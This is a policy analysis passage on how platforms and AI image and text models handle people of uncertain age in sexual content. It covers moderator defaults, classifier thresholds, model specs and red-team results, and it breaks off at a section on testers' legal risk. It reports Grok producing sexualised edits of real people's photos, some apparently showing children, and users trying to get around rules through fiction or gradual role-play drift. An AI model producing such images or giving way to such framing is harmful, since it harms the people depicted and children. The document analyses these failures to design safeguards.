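The sample rule leaves open the case of a stranger with no age document, whom some reasonable viewers would take for 17 and others for 22. A service needs a default for such people, and if it uses software it also needs a threshold. Two large companies have documented opposite defaults. In 2022 Meta was telling moderators to treat people of uncertain age as adults, and in 2025 OpenAI tuned an image classifier to label them as children. But Meta's default governed reports to the authorities, while OpenAI's governed whether a user could edit a photograph. A wrong report does far more damage than a refused edit, so a company could reasonably treat people of uncertain age as adults when deciding whether to report an image and as children when deciding whether to allow an edit.

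### Meta's instruction to moderators

Krishna (2021) first described "bumping up" in *Internet.gov*, after interviewing three current and former Facebook moderators. The moderators decided whether each suspected image broke Facebook's terms and whether to report it to NCMEC. To decide whether to report it, they put the person shown into an age category. If they couldn't tell whether the person was a minor or an adult, they had to choose "adult", which they called "bumping up". All three disagreed with the policy.

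Keller later obtained the training document, which told moderators to "err on the side of an adult". Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, confirmed the policy and gave several reasons for it:

- A mistaken report could be "life-changing" for a user who had posted a lawful image of an adult.
- The law requires companies to report "apparent" CSAM but doesn't define the word, and Davis said it was unclear whether the law would protect Meta if it reported an image by mistake.
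- More reports of little use would add to a backlog that investigators already couldn't clear.

Paul Ohm, a former federal prosecutor, told Keller that he could find no court that had come close to settling how to balance these risks. He didn't think it unreasonable for a company's lawyers to favour privacy.

Critics objected most firmly to the argument about workload. Yiota Souras, NCMEC's general counsel, said that companies should always report an image that might involve a child, and that the center's caseload shouldn't influence the decision. Dana Miller, who commanded a task force in Wisconsin, pointed out that a company can't know whether a report would help an investigation already under way. Apple, Snap and TikTok told Keller that, unlike Meta, they reported any sexual image in which someone's age was in question.

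Lianna McDonald, who runs the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, compared the decision to selling cigarettes or alcohol, where staff ask for identification if they have doubts. The comparison supports caution, but unlike shop staff, a Facebook moderator looking at a stranger's picture usually had nobody to ask.

The default also affected some children more than others. Moderators used the Tanner stages as one guide to age, although the scale's author had warned against this. Krishna notes that Black and Hispanic children tend to reach the later stages earlier, so moderators were more likely to classify them as adults. When doubtful cases are treated as adults by default, images of these children are therefore more likely to go unreported.

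### Whether the instruction still stands

It is unclear whether Meta still uses this default. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) describes its reporting to NCMEC in detail but doesn't say how moderators treat a person of uncertain age in an image.

The letter does show Meta leaning the other way on the age of account holders. If its software suggests during an exploitation investigation that a self-declared adult is a minor, Meta reports the case. NCMEC complained about false positives from this software, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Police also told Meta that they couldn't get a court's permission to request records because its reports didn't explain why it believed the user was a minor. In December 2025 Meta began marking such reports "Age Assertion Discrepancy" when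 the user claimed to be an adult and nothing in the conversation or profile contradicted the claim. A similar label on reports about images would show investigators that the age was in doubt, which the labels "adult" and "child" don't do.

Evidence from a 2026 trial in New Mexico partly supports Davis's concern about workload. An NCMEC executive testified that about two-thirds of the US units that investigate child sexual exploitation had at one time declined Meta's tips because of their poor quality (Hughes, 2026, *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*). But the problems the executive listed were viral memes and hacked accounts, which Meta could have stopped reporting without assuming that anyone of uncertain age was an adult.

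### OpenAI's classifier for uploaded photographs

When OpenAI released image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it did not let users edit photorealistic pictures of children. To enforce this, it built a classifier that gives every uploaded image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. An image showing both an adult and a child should get the "child" label. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the company tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as "child", and acknowledges that the classifier may mislabel younger-looking adults as children.

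The classifier doesn't detect whether a picture is sexual. OpenAI uses separate systems to find CSAM, and a family photograph labelled "child" is no reason to report anyone.

OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images:

| Category | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier found 97% of the 1,113 pictures of children, or about 1,080. Its precision was 0.80, meaning that 80% of the images it labelled "child" did show one, so it must have applied that label to about 1,350 images. The other 270 or so were mistakes, roughly 9% of the 2,900 images that didn't show a photorealistic child.

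Most of those mistakes were pictures of adults. The classifier failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults, so it labelled them either "child" or "no person". OpenAI also reports that the classifier recognised 99% of photorealistic people as people, so it labelled only about 20 people, adults and children combined, as "no person". It must therefore have labelled at least 185 or so of the 206 adults as "child". That is about a fifth of all the adults in the test, more than twice the 9% average, and the rate was presumably higher for adults who look young.

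The classifier missed only 3% of children, and the difference between the two groups reflects the tuning. The OpenAI system card for the newer ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't give separate figures for telling adults from children.

### The same classifier on a million uploads

More than a quarter of the test images showed children. Suppose instead that users upload a million images and 1% of them show a photorealistic child. If the error rates stay the same:

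| | Labelled "child" | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a child | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Does not | 93,000 | 897,000 | 990,000 |

Precision falls from 80% to about 9%, although the classifier hasn't changed. If 10% of the uploads showed children, slightly more than half of the "child" labels would be correct.

The 1% is invented. The calculation also assumes that the other 990,000 images resemble those in OpenAI's test, where about a third showed adults and the rest had no photorealistic person. If all 990,000 showed adults, the classifier would wrongly flag about 200,000 of them. If none showed a photorealistic person, it would flag fewer than 50,000. A company therefore can't assume that precision measured on a balanced test will hold for live traffic.

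For photo edits, 93,000 mistaken refusals may be acceptable, because an adult whose holiday photograph is refused is inconvenienced but can use other software. If a company sent 93,000 mistaken reports to NCMEC, it would be accusing thousands of innocent people of a serious crime.

### What an age buffer does

Some systems estimate an age in years instead of choosing a label. A service can then add a buffer by setting the cut-off above the legal age to allow for error, as shops do when they ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25.

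Suppose an estimator has a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, and its errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the true age. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors spread, is then:

standard deviation = 2.5 × √(π ÷ 2) ≈ 3.13 years

To pass a cut-off of 18, a person who has just turned 16 needs an estimate at least two years too high. That is 0.64 standard deviations above the true age, which happens about 26% of the time. To pass a cut-off of 25, the estimate has to be nine years too high, or 2.87 standard deviations, which happens about 0.2% of the time. The same method gives the other figures:

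| Cut-off | 16-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds flagged | 24-year-olds flagged | 30-year-olds flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 26% | 37% | 26% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 21 | 6% | 10% | 63% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 94% | 63% | 6% |

Raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 stops nearly all the minors but also flags almost every 20-year-old. A cut-off of 21 lets through more minors than 25 does and still flags most 20-year-olds. No cut-off separates the two groups well, because age estimates are often off by three years and the groups are only three or four years apart.

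Real estimators produce more large errors than this model predicts. In NIST's test, Regula's software had an average error below 2.5 years but put 2.4% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over, nearly five times the 0.5% in the table. Bias makes this worse. If the software overestimates one group's ages by two years on average, about 1.3% of that group's 16-year-olds pass a cut-off of 25, six times as many as in the table. A service should therefore base its buffer on the errors measured for each group and use the bell curve only as a first check.

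The buffer works in a shop because a flagged 20-year-old can show ID and buy the cigarettes. If a pornography site removed every film of someone estimated to be under 25, it would exclude nearly all 20-year-old performers, and if it reported them all, NCMEC would receive many reports about adults. The cut-off of 25 makes sense for deciding when to ask for proof of age, provided that someone can supply it.

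### The expected-cost rule

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the person is under 18, *F* the harm of acting if the person is an adult, and *M* the harm of failing to act if the person is a minor. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If failing to act on a minor is 99 times as harmful as acting on an adult, the service should act whenever the probability that the person is a minor is above 1%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

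Both harms change with the action, so one threshold can't serve for everything. These costs are invented:

| Action | Harm if the person is an adult (*F*) | Harm of not acting on a minor (*M*) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to a reviewer | 2 | 480 | 0.4% |
| Block an edit or a generated image | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Remove a published file | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Report it to the authorities | 100 | 300 | 25% |

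Review has the lowest threshold because it does little harm to an adult, and a file that nobody reviews may be neither removed nor reported. In this table, the harm of failing to review a minor's image therefore equals the harm of failing to remove it plus the harm of failing to report it.

In the million-upload example, a picture that OpenAI's classifier labeled "child" had about a 9% chance of showing a child. Given the harm each kind of error does, that chance is high enough to justify blocking an edit or sending a file to a reviewer, but not reporting someone, even if another system had already classified the image as sexual.

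The figure for reporting is the most open to dispute. Someone who agrees with Souras might put the harm of a missed report at 9,900 instead of 300, because a child may remain with an abuser whom nobody is looking for. The threshold then falls to 1%. Someone more worried about false accusations might leave the harm of a missed report at 300 but put the harm of a mistaken report at 900 instead of 100. The threshold then rises to 75%.

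Suppose Meta's moderators can't determine the age in 1,000 sexual images, and 100 of them show minors. Meta's default of treating everyone as an adult leaves 100 images of minors unreported, while reporting every image produces 900 mistaken reports. The default does less harm only if a missed report is less than nine times as harmful as a mistaken one. If half of the images showed minors, a missed report would have to be less harmful than a mistaken one, which is much harder to defend. Keller found that nobody could say how many images the policy misclassified, so neither Meta nor its critics could do this calculation with real figures.

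The rule also requires a real probability, and a classifier score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that someone is a minor. To learn what a score means, a service has to check how often people with that score are under 18, and repeat the check when its mix of uploads changes.

The reporting duties in US and UK law also limit how far a company can consider its own interests when it sets a threshold for reporting. It may report on weaker evidence than the law requires, but it can't require stronger evidence to avoid the expense or embarrassment of reporting.

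### How Amazon used one threshold for two actions

In 2025 Amazon scanned public web data for known CSAM before using it to train AI models. It told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The scan looked for known files and didn't estimate age, but it shows that a threshold suited to removing material can produce many false positives when a company also uses it for reporting.

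Amazon removed 1,098,047 files from the data and reported all of them to NCMEC. According to Amazon's transparency report, human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and found that the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) were false positives. Amazon retracted those reports.

The broad threshold was sensible for removing training data, because a developer loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless files from a huge collection, while keeping one abuse image could do serious harm. For reporting, the same threshold produced about 250 mistaken reports for every correct one. Amazon now has people check detections from the public web before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

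Meta has also more clearly separated the decision that an image breaks its terms from the decision to report it. In testimony to Congress, Souras said that from November 2024 Meta stopped reporting certain images that broke its terms but didn't meet the legal definition of child pornography. She estimated that this reduced reports by at most 100,000 to 200,000.

### Age records make caution cheaper

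A matched identity document nearly removes the uncertainty about a performer's age. Suppose a site has 1,000 performers aged 20 and uses a cut-off of 25. The estimator in the earlier table flags about 940 of them. If the site has matched documents for 90% of its performers, it can clear about 850 of those flagged immediately and needs more evidence for the remaining 90 or so. With good records, a site can use a cautious cut-off without excluding most young adults.

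A missing document is also more informative when a site requires records. If a site requires proof of age from everyone shown, an upload without it is unusual and deserves attention. Almost no picture on Facebook comes with proof of age, so its absence there is very weak evidence about the person.

If the site accepts a document without doing the matching that clause 2 requires, the record can disable the checks that might have found a minor.

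### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose 1,000 files are hard to judge and 100 of them show minors. Each reviewer recognises 90% of the minors but also mistakes 20% of the adults for minors. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, the result depends on how the service combines their answers:

| Treat as a minor if | Minors caught, of 100 | Adults wrongly flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says so | 90 | 180 |
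| Either of two says so | 99 | 324 |
| Both of two say so | 81 | 36 |
| At least two of three say so | 97 | 94 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree that someone is a minor means fewer adults are mistaken for minors, but more minors are missed. Acting when either reviewer sees a minor catches more minors but misjudges more adults, which may suit a temporary measure such as hiding a file. A majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, but takes up to three times as much work. Using the third reviewer only when the first two disagree saves some of that work.

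These gains shrink if reviewers make the same mistakes. If all three rely on physical development, a small adult may mislead all of them. The reviewers also have to judge the file separately. At Facebook, auditors were supposed to check moderators' decisions, but Krishna was told that some approved whatever the moderator had chosen.

Incentives can change the threshold that moderators apply, even if the written rule stays the same. Former Meta moderators told Keller that they could get poor performance reviews for making too many reports that fell outside the policy. A moderator who is penalised for mistaken reports but not for missed ones has a reason to choose "adult" even when the evidence suggests the person is a minor. A service should therefore check a sample of the files that reviewers cleared as well as those they flagged.

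### What appeals can correct

A fast appeals process reduces the harm of wrong removals. In the cost table, removing an adult's file had a cost of 20. If 80% of wrongly affected adults get their files back quickly, reducing the cost to 5 for them and leaving it at 20 for the rest, the average cost falls to 8. The threshold for removal then falls from 10% to about 4%, so the service can remove files on weaker evidence.

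This works only if adults can use the process. Someone who waits six weeks for an answer may lose most of the income from a film, and a performer who appears in another person's upload may never hear that the site removed it. The site should notify her as well as the uploader if it can, and let her send an age document privately. It shouldn't restore a file just because the uploader insists she was 18.

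Appeals do much less to repair a mistaken report. The service can restore the account and retract the report, as Amazon did, but by then police may have questioned the user or searched a home. A person should therefore check the evidence before the service reports a new image.

Appeals also give a misleading picture of a service's errors. Adults whose files are wrongly removed have a reason to complain, but an uploader whose illegal file stays online does not. A service that adjusts its threshold using appeals alone will hear almost entirely about adults treated as minors and will tend to become too lenient. It also needs complaints from people shown in images and checks on files it left up.

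### A default for the sample rule

The sample rule can now include a default for real people whose age clauses 1 to 3 don't settle:

7. Hide the file and have three reviewers judge the person's age separately. If at least two would take the person for under 18, apply clause 3. Otherwise, ask the uploader for an age document, and remove the file without a CSAM report if none arrives that can be matched to the person and the recording date. If evidence that the person was under 18 emerges at any point, apply clause 1 or 3 immediately.

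When age is uncertain, the default for publication leans towards "child", because a hidden file can be restored. Reporting requires evidence that the person was under 18, and missing proof of age alone isn't enough. If reviewers disagreed, the report should include that, much as Meta now marks reports in which the user's age is disputed.

Without the classmate's report that she was 16, the stranger could be 17 or 22, so the site hides her video. If two of the three reviewers judge her to be under 18, the site removes the video and reports it where the law requires. If two think she is an adult, the site asks the uploader for proof. It restores the video if the uploader sends a document showing that she was 22. If nothing arrives, the video stays down and the site reports nobody, although she may well have been an adult whose uploader had lost the paperwork.

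## How generative models apply the line

A hosting site that can't determine a performer's age can ask the uploader for a document, but a company whose model invents a character can consider only the request, the rest of the conversation (including any file the user supplies) and the output. A character in a story has an apparent age only if the text describes how they look.

The company lacks the best evidence of adulthood, but unlike a hosting site, it can control how old the person in an image looks. If a performer looks 16, a site can only keep the film or restrict it. A model asked for a sexual image of a 20-year-old woman can draw her so that no viewer would take her for a child.

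### The case for a stricter line

A model's refusal to draw a youthful figure doesn't take a role away from any performer, the way a ban on hosted films can, and the user can usually have a similar image of someone who looks older.

The law is also a reason for caution with photorealistic images. US and UK law both consider the impression that a synthetic figure gives, and no proof of age can rebut it. A model that aims for an apparent age close to 18 will therefore sometimes produce an illegal image by accident. Suppose users ask for 20-year-olds, and the figures' apparent ages follow a bell curve around 20 with a standard deviation of two years. About 16% will look under 18. If the model aims for 24 instead, the share falls to about 0.13%, or one image in 740.

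Generated images also strengthen the argument about cover. A photorealistic image of someone who looks 16 can lead investigators to search for a child who doesn't exist, and a model can produce thousands of such images in the time a studio needs to make one film.

### What writers and adult users reply

Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to prose, where a character has no visible face that could contradict a stated age of 19. Novels and memoirs deal with adolescence, first relationships and abuse, and the Supreme Court in *Ashcroft* treated teenage sexuality as a long-standing theme in art. Adults may also want to write privately about a relationship between two 19-year-old students, or to play a role with a chatbot that they could lawfully play with a partner.

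OpenAI has accepted part of this argument since 2024. In draft guidance quoted by *Reason* magazine columnist Brown (2024), the company said people should be free to decide how they use its models, within the limits of its usage policies.

The reply is persuasive for stories with only adult characters and for non-graphic writing about abuse. A model that treated every mention of a college or a small build as a sign of childhood would fail the writers of such work and protect no one. The reply is much weaker for an explicit scene with a 16-year-old character, because the scene may be criminal in Canada or Australia and a company that declines to help write it is not banning the book. The reply carries little weight for photorealistic images, because a figure meant to be an adult can be made to look like one.

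### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition bans sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real" (OpenAI, 2025). This is a root-level rule, so neither a user nor a developer building on the model can override it. The ban on erotica is a lower-level rule that OpenAI can vary by the user's age, and it has exceptions for artistic and scientific contexts.

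The two rules also differ when users supply their own text. The model may translate or correct a user's erotica, but not sexual content involving minors. It should therefore copy-edit a novelist's sex scene if the lovers are 19, but refuse if it infers that they are 17. The Spec allows non-graphic discussion in education and in personal accounts of harm, so an adult can describe abuse they suffered at 15.

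The Spec gives the example of a request for a sexual story about a first-year high-school pupil. The request doesn't state an age, but the model should infer one from the school year and refuse. This example is easy because a first-year pupil is usually about 14. A final-year pupil could be 17 or 18. The section doesn't cover that case, an adult character who pretends to be a pupil, or a figure described as 20 who looks 16.

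OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026, organised around five values that include harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red-line principles, which rule out using the models for child abuse, are unchanged. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The older example about the pupil has the same weakness. But the new edition discusses at length the need to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, which should help when a user states that a character is 18 but describes a child.

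OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which set the rules for users and have been in force since 20 November, prohibit the sexualisation of anyone under 18 and, separately, "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". The second phrase is in a list about teenagers' use of the products, so it could mean role-play by an underage user or role-play involving an underage character. An adult who plays a 17-year-old would break this rule only under the second reading. The policies don't mention apparent age or adults portrayed as younger. They also don't ban erotica about adults, so that restriction comes from the Model Spec.

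### ChatGPT's adult mode

The October 2025 Model Spec noted support among users and developers for a "grown-up mode" and said OpenAI was exploring one. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* reported that chief executive Sam Altman planned to offer erotica to verified adults and to stop blocking certain fiction for them. Anyone whose age the system couldn't determine would get the under-18 settings.

ChatGPT's adult-content mode had not launched by September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that OpenAI had postponed it repeatedly and no longer had a launch date. The existing limits on erotic content still applied.

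An adult mode would verify the user's age, which is no evidence of a character's age. A verified adult can still ask for a story about a 17-year-old. The model would also have to decide borderline cases much more often, because OpenAI's general restriction on erotica currently stops many requests before a character's exact age matters.

### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Civitai

Like Facebook, Anthropic and Google avoid many of these decisions by excluding explicit content. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 banned sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, and defined a child as anyone under 18 in every country. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app exclude pornography and erotic content, as well as anything that sexualises children. Under either company's rules, an explicit scene with a 24-year-old who looks 17 is excluded because it is explicit. Apparent age still matters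 for milder requests, such as one for a figure in swimwear, and for deciding what to report.

xAI, the company behind the Grok model, allows more. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people. But its published instructions to Grok put no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults, even with dark or violent themes. Civitai, a website where people share image models, also allows sexual images of adults while banning those of minors. In May 2025 it stopped hosting models made to reproduce real people's likenesses.

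In the table, "not settled" again means that the rule described here doesn't answer the question.

| Developer | Explicit material about adults | Sexual material about fictional minors | Adult character who looks under 18 | Adult character playing a minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Restricted, with exceptions such as art | Banned | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic | Banned | Banned | Banned if explicit | Banned if explicit |
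| Google | Banned | Banned | Banned if explicit | Banned if explicit |
| xAI | Allowed in fiction | Banned | Not settled | Not settled |

A developer that allows explicit material needs an answer in the last two columns, and the closest xAI had to one was a sentence about vocabulary.

### What "teenage" and "girl" imply

xAI publishes some of Grok's instructions in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In January 2026 Ars Technica reported that they told Grok that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage". They also told the model to assume good intent and not to make worst-case assumptions without evidence. The same document prohibited help with creating CSAM.

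The sentence is true as a statement about language. 18- and 19-year-olds are teenagers, and many adults call grown women girls. The study of pornography titles described earlier found the general word for a teenager too ambiguous to indicate that someone was below the age of consent. A filter that treated either word as proof of childhood would make many mistakes.

The "necessarily imply" sentence sets the wrong standard for sexual requests, because a model should take care even when a word only might refer to a minor. "Teenage" covers seven ages, and five of them are under 18. Most people who use the word in a sexual request may still mean an adult, but even if 19 out of 20 do, the remaining 5% is above the 2% threshold for blocking an image in the earlier cost table. The sentence also includes no guidance on how a model should handle that doubt.

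A user's good intent doesn't change what an image shows. A user who meant to request a woman of 19 may still receive a picture of someone who looks 15. Assuming good intent is still a reasonable default for many questions, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells its models to assume the best when a user's intent is unclear, provided no other rule forbids the answer.

xAI could have kept the point about language and added an action: "These words do not settle a character's age. In a sexual request, make every character unmistakably adult, or decline."

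### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it published many of the results on the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted revealing clothing such as underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so its estimates do not show how many images were illegal. The figure for children also depends on how old the people in the images looked to the researchers.

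On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission began a formal investigation on 26 January.

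These events don't show that the sentence about "teenage" and "girl" caused the images. Most of the complaints concerned edits to photographs of real people, whose ages didn't depend on the words in a request. Grok could have produced the same edits without the sentence if its checks on uploaded photographs and finished images were weak. To measure the sentence's effect, xAI would have to run the same requests with and without it.

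### A rule for sexual requests

The sample rule for hosted material needs a companion for requests to a generative model:

1. Decline if the request, the conversation or an uploaded file makes a character under 18, or if several details together imply it. This includes an adult character who plays a minor, unless the character is so clearly mature that nobody could believe the role.
2. If the age is unclear, make every character unmistakably adult, or decline.
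3. Block an image if it gives the main impression of someone under 18, whatever age the request states.
4. Don't make a sexual image from a photograph of a real person without proof of that person's age when it was taken and of their consent.
5. Apply clauses 1 and 2 again whenever a story introduces a character or changes a character's age.

This rule differs most from the hosting rule in clause 2. A site must decide what an existing film shows, while a model can resolve the doubt by changing what it makes. Clause 1 treats role-play like clause 5 of the hosting rule, so a service that both hosts and generates material won't generate a scene it would remove as an upload. Neither rule settles whether to report a request, which depends on the law and on what the user asked for or uploaded.

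### Training data

Developers can start to apply the line before training a model. OpenAI removes CSAM and other material that exploits children from its training data to prevent models from learning to produce it, and reports confirmed CSAM to the authorities. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also describes using classifiers to reduce explicit material in the data.

Removing CSAM from training data isn't enough, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on photographs of astronauts and photographs of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like may be able to combine the two. Principles published in 2024 by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, another US nonprofit, therefore advise developers to keep images of children apart from adult sexual material in training data. Developers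 can still train on both family photographs and pornography, but in separate models.

Adult content that signals youth makes this separation harder. A lawful film of a verified 24-year-old who looks 16 contains no child, but a model learns only from the pixels and any caption, so it can learn from the film what a sexual image of someone who looks 16 is like. A developer that trains on adult material should therefore filter by apparent age as well as by age records. This is stricter than the sample hosting rule, but it doesn't harm the performer, whose film stays online, and the developer loses only one item from a huge collection.

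A cut-off well above 18, such as 25, suits this filter, because wrongly discarding images of young adults does little harm.

### Refusal, then checks on the request and the image

The next safeguard is the model itself, which developers train to decline some requests and change others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI tried to provoke images that broke its rules in any category, from violence to sexual content. Of the images the model generated, 22.0% broke the rules in standard mode and 6.7% in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons first and has learned to turn bad requests into safe ones.

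Separate software then examines the request and the finished image. For the images that broke the rules, OpenAI measured how many each check would have caught:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the check on the request | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the check on the image | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
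| Missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

The checks caught a smaller share in thinking mode, probably because the model had already dealt with the more obvious requests. Overall, 99.1% of attempts ended safely in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode.

The two checks also mostly missed different images. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the same 20 or so images in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. This is a good reason to use both for age, since the check on the request can catch a stated age of 16 even if the figure looks 20, while the check on the image can catch a figure who looks 16 even if the request said 20. However, OpenAI pooled all its categories, so these numbers don't show how well either check judges age.

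An uploaded photograph needs its own check because it may show a real child. OpenAI's 2025 classifier checked photographs uploaded for editing and was tuned to label people of uncertain age as children.

### The sexual-content test of Images 2.5

In September 2026 OpenAI published results for the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, the main one called Sunburst and a second called Flare. It gave them prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, and reported sexual content separately:

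| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

Sunburst's rate is a quarter of the older model's, but the differences in unsafe images aren't statistically significant. The percentages fit a test of 193 prompts in which Sunburst showed one unsafe image, Flare two and the older model four. With one failure in 193, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate on similar prompts extends to almost 3%. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors, and a single wrong label could halve or double such a small count.

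The category covers sexual content in general, so an unsafe image in this test might show an obvious adult. OpenAI says it runs several sets of tests on higher-risk categories involving minors, but the card gives no separate result for apparent age. The 0.52% therefore doesn't measure how often the system shows a sexualised figure who looks under 18. It also doesn't measure how often the system refuses lawful requests, because every prompt in the test was meant to break the rules.

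The test shows how heavily the service relies on blocking. Across all categories, 77.0% of the prompts given to Sunburst produced a safe image. Only 10.4% of sexual prompts did, and the moderation software blocked nearly all the rest.

### What happens to the account

A single request may be too ambiguous to judge, but a series of requests can show what a user wants. A user who asks for a picture of a "girl" and accepts a clearly adult figure gives little cause for concern, but one who then repeatedly asks for the figure to look younger gives much more. OpenAI uses classifiers that take account of context. Its staff review a conversation only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, so they won't see conversations that the classifiers miss.

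OpenAI reports and bans people who try to generate or upload CSAM, and it looks for banned users who open new accounts. If an attempt happens in another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, and it bans developers who don't fix persistent problems.

OpenAI's response to requests for CSAM now has more steps. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) reported in November that ChatGPT may warn people who seek CSAM, and that they can be suspended temporarily or, after repeated violations, removed permanently. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. The company still commits in its usage policies to reporting apparent CSAM.

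Warnings suit ambiguous requests because a mistaken warning does an adult far less harm than a mistaken report. They are a poor response to an upload of real abuse imagery because a child may need help.

### Long role-play

A conversation can begin within the rules and gradually break them, even if no single request would fail a check on its own. In text role-play, this drift has several causes.

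A story's facts can change as it goes on. A character introduced as 25 may remember school in one scene, and the next scene may take place there. The sexual content may come dozens of messages after the only mention of age, so a classifier that examines each message separately can't connect the two. The model may also lose the earlier message. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long to process, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts.

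Models also tend to continue in the style of what they have already written, so one reply that goes slightly too far makes the next more likely to do the same. To prevent this, the Model Spec gives a model's earlier messages no authority over how the model interprets the rules.

Small risks add up over a long conversation. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, a conversation of 200 replies has an 18% chance of at least one violation. If the model also drifts, the chance per reply would rise as the conversation went on, so a test of single replies would understate the risk.

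A developer can reduce the problem by keeping a short record of each character's age outside the conversation and checking it before any sexual scene. If a character is recorded as 25 and a flashback makes them 16, the record changes and the model declines the scene. If the conversation has never given an age, clause 2 applies. The record can also keep software from blocking a lawful scene between two adults because one of them mentioned a 12-year-old daughter much earlier.

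OpenAI reports that some users have tried to get sexual content about minors by presenting it as fiction or role-play. The rule against such content therefore has to apply to fiction too, although most people who write fiction with a model aren't trying to get around it.

### Models that people run themselves

Most of these safeguards are part of the service that runs the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A person who runs one on their own computer doesn't have to use the developer's checks on requests and images, and has no account for the developer to suspend. Anderegg, the defendant in the US case described earlier, allegedly made his images this way with Stable Diffusion.

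A downloaded model keeps the effects of its refusal training and data filtering, but further training can weaken its refusals or teach it what its developer left out. A developer can't recall copies that people already have. When Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 in 2022, people could keep using the earlier version.

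Images 2.5 is not open-weight, but its moderation software stopped 89% of the sexual test prompts. If an open-weight model behaved similarly without such software, many of those prompts could produce an unsafe image. Developers of open-weight image models therefore have a stronger reason to keep sexual material and depictions of children apart in the training data, and to test the model without outside filters before release.

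Websites that host these models can also refuse to distribute any built to produce sexual images of young-looking figures, and they can check what users generate on the site. A company that builds a service on an open model can add its own checks. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a CSAM image classifier, with guidance on integrating it into a child safety system, but someone who wants to make illegal images at home won't install it.

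## Testing and auditing the line

The most direct way to test whether an image model will sexualise a figure who looks 16 is to request such an image, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has made something that may be illegal to create or possess. Similarly, a hosting site can measure how many minors its classifier misses only by running it on CSAM, which a company can't simply collect for that purpose. Most tests therefore use a lawful substitute, and the results are less reliable the more the substitute differs from the real material.

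Developers face legal risk even if they don't test. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) concludes that providing a generative model can itself expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability. The risk depends partly on the kind of image, the moderation policy and the model's intended purpose.

### Legal risk for testers in the United States

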